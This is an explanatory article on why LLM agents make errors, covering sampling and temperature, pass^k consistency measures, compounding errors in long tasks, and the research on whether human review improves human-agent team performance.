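# Human oversight of fallible LLM agents: errors in planning and execution, and when human involvement helps

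## What does it mean to say that an LLM agent is never perfect?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. An LLM agent is an LLM given a goal and a set of tools. It chooses actions, calls the tools, reads the results and continues until the task is done. People use agents to book travel, pay bills and write software, and the agents sometimes make mistakes. Human oversight means that a person reviews, corrects or stops an agent's work. This may not improve the work, because reviewers make mistakes too.

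*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of 248 people who used an LLM agent for everyday tasks, argues that user involvement "can be necessary" for the best joint performance because such agents are "never perfect due to probabilistic uncertainty". This plausible argument combines several claims, and separating them requires some understanding of what is probabilistic about a language model and how an agent gets from a request to a booked ticket.

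### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 200,000. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

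Chance enters when the model picks the next token. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) compares this step to throwing a dart at random at a line of length one. The line is divided into one piece for each token, and the length of each piece is its token's probability. The model picks the token whose piece the dart hits, so it picks the most probable token most often, but not always.

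Suppose an agent is writing a travel plan and has got as far as "search for a flight leaving in the". Say the model gives "morning" a probability of 70%, "evening" 20% and "afternoon" 10% (the figures are invented). One run in five will then continue with "evening". A setting called temperature changes these odds before the throw. If token $v$ has score $z_v$ and the temperature is $T$, the probability of $v$ is

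$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T = 1$ the odds stay as they were. At $T = 0.5$ "morning" rises to 91% and "evening" falls to 7%; at $T = 2$ "morning" drops to 52%. As $T$ approaches zero the most probable token wins every time. Picking that token outright, with no dart at all, goes by the name of greedy decoding. Another common setting, top-p, discards the unlikeliest tokens before the throw and keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%.

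LLMs pick each token partly at random, mostly because always picking the most likely one produces dull text that tends to fall into loops. According to Aboulalaâ, the default temperature in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs is 1.0, and several leading models now reject any other sampling settings, so their users cannot turn the randomness off.

A model given the same text computes the same next-token probabilities each time, so the only randomness is in drawing a token from them. Training raises the probability of whichever token came next in the training data, regardless of whether the statement is true. A high-probability continuation is therefore a typical one, which is often correct but sometimes a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement that is false. So an agent can go wrong by drawing an unlikely token when the probabilities are good, or by drawing a likely one when the probabilities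 favor an error.

### From a model to an agent

On its own, a model can only write text. Barolo gives the example of a model asked about today's weather in Vienna. Without a weather service, it can either make something up or reply that it cannot answer. To let models use tools, developers train them to write a structured request when the task calls for it, naming a function and filling in its parameters. The surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

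Repeating that process produces an agent. The programmer Simon Willison, who had gathered 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *Trustworthy agents*, from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, emphasizes self-direction, meaning that the model determines its own process and tool use instead of following a script.

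He and colleagues studied a plan-then-execute agent, which first wrote a full step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into one action. Other agents plan a little, act, look at the result and plan again. The researchers preferred separating planning from execution because a finished plan gives users an overview of the task and makes it easier for them to step in.

One of their tasks makes a convenient running example. A user asks for a morning flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow and a flight back tomorrow night. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, wrote a plan with four main steps and twelve sub-steps. It then made four tool calls:

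| Main step of the plan | Tool call |
|---|---|
| 1. Search outbound flight | Search flights: London to Amsterdam, tomorrow, morning |
| 2. Book outbound flight | Book flight: number from the first search, economy class |
| 3. Search return flight | Search flights: Amsterdam to London, tomorrow, evening |
| 4. Book return flight | Book flight: number from the second search, economy class |

The calls depend on one another. Step 2 needs a flight number from the search in step 1, so the agent must read that result before it can fill in the next request. The plan, the calls and their parameters are all text, so the model samples every token in them. Writing "evening" instead of "morning" would be a one-word slip in a chat, but here it makes the agent book the wrong ticket.

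He and colleagues marked this plan and these calls as correct, and both match the study's reference sequence of actions. But the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday and then asks for flights tomorrow, which a human travel agent might well have questioned. The agent also chose economy class without being asked to. How close an agent comes to perfect depends on the standard someone has written for judging it.

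### The argument in steps

He and colleagues make their case in a few lines. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. LLM agents are probabilistic.
2. So they sometimes err, in the plan or in carrying it out.
3. People can fix those errors.
4. So human involvement can be necessary for complementary team performance, that is, for a human and an AI together to do better than either would alone.

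The strength of the conclusion depends on what "can" means. If it means only that there are tasks in which a person improves on the agent, one such task is enough to make the conclusion true. The researchers had one, a currency order with two transactions. The agent working alone got it wrong every time, but a few participants corrected it by editing the plan.

The three premises are not nearly enough to support the conclusion as a general rule for using agents. People may spoil correct plans, as happened in the study, and a second program might also be able to catch the error. He and colleagues do not defend the general rule, and they warn that too much human involvement can be undesirable. But someone deciding whether to involve a person would need something closer to the general rule than to the single example.

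### Three meanings of "never perfect"

Calling an LLM agent "never perfect" may mean that its outputs vary between runs. This is true of agents that sample, and the variation is often harmless. One run may book a flight at seven and the next a flight at eight, and both satisfy the request. Exact repetition is rare. Even if the most likely token had a 90% probability at every step, a 100-token plan would consist entirely of most likely tokens in only about one in 38,000 runs. Repetition is not a sign of quality either, since an agent that writes a bad plan under greedy decoding will write the same bad plan every time. Variation and error are therefore separate properties, and inferring that an agent sometimes errs because it is probabilistic requires the further claim that some of its possible outputs are wrong. Experiments are needed to determine how much of agents' actual failure comes from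 sampling.

"Never perfect" may also mean that a particular agent currently makes some errors on particular tasks, which observation is enough to establish. Working alone, the agent in the flight example got the booking right 98% of the time. For newer systems, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the finding that models still hallucinate and are less reliable in projects with many steps. Such observations apply to specific models at a specific time and are weak evidence about the next model.

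The phrase may also mean that nobody will ever be able to eliminate errors, even in future systems. Observed failures can't establish this, however many there are. Nor can a run of successes establish perfection, since an agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without an error. A claim about all possible agents needs an argument from how they work, and the formula for sampling seems to provide one, since it gives every token a probability above zero. Aboulalaâ estimates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one.

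That argument has two weaknesses. Top-p sampling sets the probability of the tokens it discards to exactly zero. And a probability "above zero" could be one in a trillion, which is too small a risk to justify human review.

A more serious argument that errors are unavoidable rests on a theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which Aboulalaâ cites. It gives a lower bound on the hallucination rate of any calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match actual frequencies. The bound is on the order of the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. But Aboulalaâ also points out that further training on human feedback tends to make models less calibrated. And when an agent can look up a flight, it doesn't have to rely on what its model learned in training. The theorem alone therefore does not show that an agent must keep booking wrong flights.

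Only one of these meanings, that agents make some errors at a given time, follows from observation alone. Variation can also be observed, but it doesn't establish imperfection unless someone shows that some of the variants are wrong. The phrase "due to probabilistic uncertainty" suggests that agents will be imperfect for as long as they sample. The argument for human involvement doesn't need this stronger claim. Current errors are enough to make a person potentially useful now, but an argument based on them holds only while agents keep making errors.

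### What a team has to beat

Complementary team performance has an exact definition. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used the idea as a standard for AI that advises human decision-makers: the team should be more accurate than the person alone and more accurate than the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state it formally. Take a set of cases $D$ with known right answers, and let $L$ be the loss, a measure of how much error each party makes on them. A team achieves complementary performance on $D$ if

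$$L_{\text{team}}(D) < \min\{L_{\text{human}}(D),\ L_{\text{AI}}(D)\}$$

and otherwise does not. Imagine a hundred flight requests, of which a person working alone gets ten wrong and the agent alone six. A team that gets four wrong passes. A team that gets eight wrong fails, although the person has clearly benefited from the help, because the traveller would have been better off leaving the agent to it.

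Establishing complementary performance requires results for the human alone and the agent alone. He et al. had the agent work alone in one condition, but nobody did the tasks without it, so their data can show people improving on the agent but not complementary performance in the strict sense. Ferrario et al. caution that the measure is relative, so a team that performs badly can still meet it if its members do even worse alone. They also note that it can be applied only once the right answers are known, and that it ignores the size of the gain and the time and attention it took.

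A human-AI team contains a human by definition, so saying that human involvement is necessary for complementary team performance is trivially true and gives no reason to prefer such teams. The substantive claim is that the best result achievable under any arrangement requires a person. For this to hold in terms of the formula, some way of working together must have a lower loss than the agent has alone, and no arrangement without a person can have a loss as low.

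A person working with an imperfect AI can do worse than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which AI systems explained their advice to people, and found no clear evidence that any team outperformed its AI. In one experiment, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose cases where people and the AI were about equally accurate, and these did produce teams that performed better than either member alone.

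Theory suggests why results differ. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), complementary performance is possible only when the AI is strong enough to help the person but not strong enough to replace them, and there may be no level of AI ability that meets both conditions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that, besides accuracy, much depends on error correlation, the degree to which the human and the AI make mistakes on the same cases.

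Whether LLM agents sometimes err because they are probabilistic depends on whether randomness causes their failures and on where errors enter a long task. How long the argument stays valid depends on whether better models or automatic checks can remove those errors. The argument also assumes that people can fix errors, which depends on how good a reviewer has to be, what people did when they edited and supervised an agent's plans, and whether they can recognise a plausible result that is wrong. The conclusion depends on whether a person and an agent together do better than the better of the two alone, and on when the person intervenes and what that person sees. Where the agent is right more often than the person, it also depends on whether there are reasons other than accuracy to involve anyone. The answers affect how to divide the work between people and agents.

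## Is randomness the reason agents fail?

Variation and error are separate properties, so the claim that agents err because they are probabilistic needs evidence. The obvious way to get it is to give an agent the same task many times. If the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, something that varies between runs is making the difference. If it fails every time, as He and colleagues' agent did on the currency order, the cause is probably something else.

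### Counting repeated successes

The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds on task $x$ with probability $p_x$, and its runs are independent, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{the average of } p_x^k \text{ over all tasks}$$

A steady agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest succeeds on 70% of its runs. So does an erratic agent that has a 70% chance of solving any given task on each run. Another measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.

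| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| pass^3 (all three runs succeed) | 70% | 34% |
| pass@3 (at least one of three succeeds) | 70% | 97% |
| pass^10 | 70% | 3% |

These two are the extremes. For an average success rate $\bar p$, pass^k lies between $\bar p^k$ and $\bar p$, and where an agent falls in that range shows how much its results vary from run to run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also separates variation across runs from differences across tasks, which a single average mixes together.

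Nobody knows the true $p_x$, so researchers run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and compute $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the fraction of possible sets of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. For a task with 7 successes in 10 runs and $k = 3$, this is 35/120, or about 29%.

The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single run, but only 25% on every one of eight runs.

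More recent models also differ in consistency. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, and ran each task 20 times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 61.9% of runs and GPT-6 Astra on 58.3%, but Sol succeeded all 20 times on only 22.0% of the tasks, compared with 46.9% for Astra. Choosing between them by average success rate would therefore favour the much less consistent agent.

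The share of failures that are intermittent depends on the model and the task. In the same tests, the open model Qwen3.8-27B failed on 48.3% of runs. It never solved 10.65% of the tasks in 20 attempts, but almost four fifths of its failures were on tasks that it solved at least once. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 17 engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times.

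Other failures recur. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, includes one class of tasks on which 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero and the best reached 11.1%. The same failures occurred on every attempt, so running the agent again would have wasted money.

Better models seem to reduce mainly intermittent failures. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, at finding the causes of faults in computer systems. Luna solved 32–36% of cases on some passes but not others, compared with 7–8% for Sol. The share of cases never solved in three passes was only 2 to 7 percentage points lower for Sol.

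### Where the uncertainty comes from

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, classify variation by where it enters: in drawing tokens, in the servers that run the model, in the text that the program assembles for each call, in the code that turns output into actions, or in the tools and the outside world. This is useful for tracing why two runs differed. But an agent can fail without any of these varying, so explaining failure requires a somewhat different list:

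| Source | In the flight example | Do results vary between runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The agent draws "evening" although "morning" was likelier | Yes |
| Changes in the environment | The cheapest flight sells out between two runs | Yes |
| Ambiguous instructions | "Tomorrow night" could mean six o'clock or eleven | Only if the agent's reading changes |
| Unstable choice of strategy | One run books each leg as it goes, another checks both first | Yes |
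| Missing knowledge | The agent has no way of knowing when the traveller's meeting ends | Often not |

The categories overlap, because a vague request can let sampling noise cause errors. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent that writes a database query for "active" records in one run and for "active" or "pending" records in another. The immediate cause could be a few tokens sampled differently. But if the user had said which records to include, the model would probably have given one version nearly all the probability, and sampling noise would hardly have mattered.

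Much of the variation is in such details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the runs scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same arguments. In the flight example, such an agent would always search and then book, but wouldn't always enter the same date or cabin. In a long task, a small difference like this can also change everything that follows.

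### Taking the randomness out

At temperature zero, an agent always picks the most probable token and does no random sampling, yet it often gives different answers to the same input. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the order of addition depends on the batch. If two tokens almost tie for the highest score, a change in the last digit can swap them, and the model then continues from a different text.

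Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, removed this effect as well as the sampling. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents do desktop computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. One strong agent, Agent S3 running GPT-5, had solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers wanted to know why it solved about 42% of the tasks in some runs but not others.

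For three smaller open models, they compared ordinary sampling with temperature-zero decoding, using software that gives the same output whatever else is in the batch. In a further condition, each model also wrote a plan in advance from the instruction and the first screenshot, and followed that same plan on every run. These are the pass^3 scores:

| Model | Sampling | Deterministic | Deterministic, with a fixed plan |
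|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.219 |
| OpenCUA | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.169 |

Deterministic decoding changed each model's single-run failure rate by less than four percentage points, raising it for Qwen and lowering it for the other two. With sampling, the three models failed on between 67% and 77% of runs.

An agent's failure rate depends mostly on the probabilities that the model has learned, while sampling determines which runs fail. Suppose a model solves a task on seven runs out of ten when its outputs are sampled. Deterministic decoding makes every run identical, so the model would either always solve the task or always fail it. Across many tasks, these gains and losses may roughly cancel out, leaving the overall failure rate about the same.

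Some variation also remained under deterministic decoding. Qwen succeeded on 29.3% of single runs but had a pass^3 of only 16.6%. The two figures would be equal if the agent were deterministic and the desktop were identical in every run. Something outside the model must therefore have differed between runs, perhaps a page that loaded more slowly or a website that had changed.

The fixed plan did not solve the problem either. It undid Qwen's loss, made little difference to OpenCUA and took away most of UI-TARS's gain. A plan written before the agent has acted may be bad, and every run then follows it.

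The researchers tested sensitivity to the environment by changing settings that had nothing to do with the tasks: the wallpaper, cursor size, icon theme, timezone and position of the dock. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557, GPT-5's from 0.454 to 0.416 and Kimi K2.5's from 0.357 to 0.355. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that randomness may help agents adapt to such small changes, which would explain why removing it can backfire. That may be right, but they didn't test it directly, since the models they made deterministic were not the ones they tried on altered desktops.

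### Making the request clearer

The same researchers also tried improving the instructions without changing the randomness. Some of the original requests were ambiguous. One asked the agent to make Times New Roman "the default font", which could mean for the open document or for all future ones. Another asked for a "note" on a slide. The agent added a comment when the benchmark required speaker notes, but its reading was reasonable, as was the agent's reading of the font request.

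GPT-5 rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success. In two other conditions the agents kept the original instructions but could retry up to five times after a failure. They received either a bare notice that the attempt had failed or an explanation from a simulated user, played by a language model. The pass^3 scores were:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
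| Original instructions | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Retries after a bare failure notice | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Retries after an explanation | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt at a clear request did about as well as several attempts at a vague one. Kimi gained much more from retrying. All three did better with explanations than with bare failure notices.

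On single runs, clarification raised GPT-5's success rate from 57.6% to 68.1%, which removed about a quarter of its failures. But the gap between its single-run success and its pass^3 narrowed only slightly, from 12.2 points to 10.5. Clarification seems to have mostly corrected wrong results and done less to make the agent more consistent. The gap shrank more for Claude, from 9.0 points to 5.8, and grew for Kimi.

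However, GPT-5 wrote the clarifications after reading the evaluation script, the program that decides whether the agent has succeeded, and a real user has no such script. One request asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but a faulty script accepted exactly three pieces of text, so the "clarified" version asked for three. Another clarification resolved an ambiguity but also supplied missing knowledge by giving the web address of the researcher profile that the agent was supposed to find, and success on that task rose from 0% to 100%. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten tasks by hand, 20 because the new wording had made them impossible and 5 because it had made them too easy.

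The simulated user had inside information about what the script checked. When an agent turned off "Dim screen when inactive", as the instruction asked, the simulated user told it to change a different setting because the script checked that one. The rise from 0.454 to 0.576 is therefore probably more than a user could achieve just by saying more precisely what they want. The retry results have a similar problem, because they depend on a reliable way to detect failed attempts.

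Other benchmarks have faulty tasks too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous requests. The agents were noticeably more accurate on the 26 sound tasks, so some of what looks like agent error comes from mistakes in the test.

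Strategy matters too, at least for some models. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues started from the clarified instructions and had a model compare successful and failed runs of a task, then write a plan for the next attempts. After two rounds, pass^3 rose from 0.576 to 0.651 for GPT-5 and from 0.382 to 0.424 for Kimi, but fell slightly for Claude, from 0.673 to 0.662. Unlike the fixed plans in the earlier test, these plans were based on what had worked in previous runs. They also depended on correct labels for which runs had succeeded, which a deployed agent would not normally have.

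### Does reliability improve with accuracy?

If errors were simply noise around a competent core, one might expect more accurate models to become steadier as well. Rabanser and colleagues tested this on 15 models that appeared between early 2024 and May 2026, running every task five times. Besides the airline tasks, they used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Their twelve metrics cover four aspects of reliability:

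| Aspect | What the metrics capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and a similar cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
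| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results when it does |

The metric for consistent outcomes averages $(2p_x - 1)^2$ over all tasks. It equals 1 if the agent either always solves or always fails each task, and 0 if it solves every task half the time. The steady agent from the earlier example scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.16, although both succeed on 70% of runs. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the steady agent is easier to manage, because its operator can find out which tasks it fails and stop assigning it those tasks. However, a high score doesn't mean the agent is successful, since an agent that fails every task also scores 1.

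Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of tackling a task. The agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, whereas *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found high agreement on order. The findings may differ because open-ended web research leaves more room for reordering than short sequences of tool calls.

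Most models handled failing tools well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. The new wording contained the same information, so ambiguity can't explain the drop, and sampling noise alone can't either. The models had apparently learned to respond to a request's wording as well as to what it asks for. Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better than older ones at telling which of their answers were wrong.

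The study covers two benchmarks with one agent design for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Newer models have been released since. GPT-6 Astra's results in Li and colleagues' tests suggest that consistency has not permanently stalled. They also support the view that accuracy and consistency are separate, since Astra was far more consistent than GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly less accurate.

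### How much of the premise survives

LLM agents are probabilistic and they make errors, but randomness explains those errors less well than it seems to. Sampling does cause failures on tasks that an agent can sometimes solve, and for some models those are most of the failures. But when researchers removed the sampling, the failure rate hardly changed. Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 more than deterministic decoding helped any of the three smaller models, though the comparison isn't fair because the models were different and the clarifications drew on the evaluation script. None of these studies applied both remedies to the same model, so we don't know from them what percentage of errors is due to randomness.

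The phrase "probabilistic uncertainty," used by He and colleagues, is easier to defend if it includes uncertainty about what the user wants. An agent that cannot tell whether "note" means a comment or speaker notes faces that uncertainty even if its decoding is deterministic. A better model might guess right more often, but only the user knows which meaning was intended.

The cause of a failure also affects whether it helps to involve a person. If an agent fails by chance, a program could run the task again and compare the results, and it isn't obvious that a person would do better. If it fails because it lacks knowledge, a person helps only if they have that knowledge. But if it fails because the request was vague, the user knows what they meant and the agent doesn't, however good its model is.

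## Where do errors enter a long task, and how do they spread?

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still fail most long tasks. Booking the flights took four tool calls, but repairing software may take hundreds of steps, any of which can go wrong. How often these errors make the whole task fail depends on whether the agent notices and fixes them, and on whether one error makes the next more likely.

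### The compounding-error model

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, its steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It then gets the first two steps right with probability $p \times p$, the first three with probability $p^3$, and all $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 4 steps | Success over 100 steps | Task length at which success falls to 50% |
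|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 98% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 90% | 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks it can complete half the time ten times longer. The paper argues that slow progress on single steps can therefore accompany fast progress on long tasks.

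The model assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. Suppose instead that it catches and fixes a share $c$ of its wrong steps before they do any harm. A step then ruins the task with probability $(1-p)(1-c)$, so

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1-(1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

If the agent is 99% accurate at each step and fixes half of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 99.5%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. To reach 90%, it would have to fix about nine errors in ten. The formula gives the same result whether the agent, a program or a person fixes the errors, but it leaves out the damage done when a reviewer "fixes" correct steps.

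### When the steps are not alike

Real steps differ in difficulty, so agents with the same average accuracy per step can complete very different shares of their tasks. Consider two invented cases in which agents get 99% of steps right on average, for which the simple formula gives 37% success over 100 steps. In the first, the agent makes no errors on half of the tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, so it completes 57% of all tasks. In the second, every task has 99 steps that the agent always gets right and one that it always gets wrong, so it completes none.

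The formula therefore underestimates success when errors are concentrated in a few tasks. It overestimates success when errors are concentrated in a few steps that every run has to pass through, or when its accuracy figure comes from the early steps and the agent then gets worse.

An error that makes further errors more likely does extra harm only if the agent can recover from errors, because it then has more of them to fix and may be worse at fixing them. If the agent cannot recover, the first error has already ruined the task.

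It is hard to tell from success rates alone whether agents get better or worse during a task. METR, which tests AI systems, compares agents' success rates with the time people need for the same tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explained these data with a constant failure rate. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. For an 80% success rate, tasks would have to be about a third as long. In 2026 Ord revised this view and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

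*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data don't support the conclusion that an agent's failure rate declines during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. In the paper's first hypothetical example, the failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to decline because the success rate never falls below 50%, however long the tasks become.

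Repeated runs allow a better test. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the rate declines as a task goes on, the two-hour run should succeed more often than that. Zhao found no sign of a declining rate for any model in METR's data, and for the five strongest models in an earlier release, the rate seemed to rise. In the later release, the rise was no longer detectable when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The test also assumes, among other things, that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour.

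### Errors in carrying out a correct plan

Sinha and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to separate execution errors from planning errors. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model was given both the plan (the words) and all the knowledge it needed (the dictionary), its remaining mistakes were execution errors.

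All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although most of the smaller ones were just as accurate on a single turn. A correct plan is therefore not enough, and He et al. also saw good plans go wrong in execution.

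Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, possibly because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To test these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with one that contained a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an entirely correct record, the smaller models did worse than on turn 1, so length played a part. But the models also did worse as the share of wrong answers increased.

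The researchers call this self-conditioning. They inserted the errors themselves, so the experiment shows that earlier errors cause later ones, at least on this task. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue text in typical ways, and a text full of wrong answers usually continues with another. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate when the long record was correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Showing them only the most recent turns helped more.

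Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did much better. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because training rewards these models for solving the task and not just for continuing the text, and because the record they are given leaves out their earlier reasoning. Their written reasoning also did not refer to their earlier answers.

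Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. The researchers measured how many numbers each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six. Among the thinking models, the totals were 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. In the compounding-error model, GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. These are all models from 2025.

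A running total is much simpler than most work people give to agents, and the experiment counted any mistake as a failure even if the model later corrected it. Real agents also have to refer back to earlier results, such as a flight number, so they can't avoid self-conditioning by ignoring what they did before. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This estimate is rough because it is often unclear in such tasks which steps are correct. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents that run on small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail.

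### Hiding the history

If an agent's earlier errors mislead it, one remedy is to hide them. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this on puzzles, with the winning strategy included in the prompt. One puzzle, Checkers Jumping, requires the player to swap a row of red pieces with an equally long row of blue ones, which takes 168 moves with 12 pieces on each side. The researchers called the model separately for each move and showed it only the current board.

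Making each move in a separate call generally worked better than letting the model make many moves in one response. But it also made errors irreversible, because the next call started from the wrong board with no record of the moves that had produced it. With 12 pieces a side, OpenAI's o4-mini never solved the puzzle this way. It got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, typically because it left out a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. Voting among repeated attempts raised success only to 16%, since most attempts at a hard move contained the same error.

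This resembles the second invented case, in which a single bad step ruins every run. The hard moves also differed between models, so the puzzle alone does not explain why those moves were hard.

Pushkin and Abbé propose LEAD, a method that restores a little context. When several attempts at a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current board and from the one before it. A program discards predictions that contradict the moves already made, then chooses the next move that clearly has the most votes. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of puzzles with 12 pieces a side and 76% of those with 13, but used about 15 times as many tokens as with isolated moves.

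Looking ahead helps partly because a correct beginning makes the following moves more accurate. On a puzzle with 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two or three moves earlier. This is the reverse of self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely. Deleting an agent's whole history therefore removes useful correct steps along with the errors, so it would be better to correct the history. That is easier in a puzzle, where a program can compare exact boards, than in a task where no one has written down the correct state.

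### How often agents recover

Agents working on more realistic tasks do fix many of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents on desktop and web tasks. The agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without outside help, close to the 50% in the recovery example above. The median time to recovery was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 66%.

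Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they fixed all of their errors, 18% of those on which they fixed only some, and 21% of those on which they fixed none. One remaining error can make a run fail no matter how many others the agent fixes, so fixing half of the errors doesn't rescue half of the runs.

After fixing one error, agents fixed 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can reuse their earlier fix. The difference could also arise because some types of error are easy to fix.

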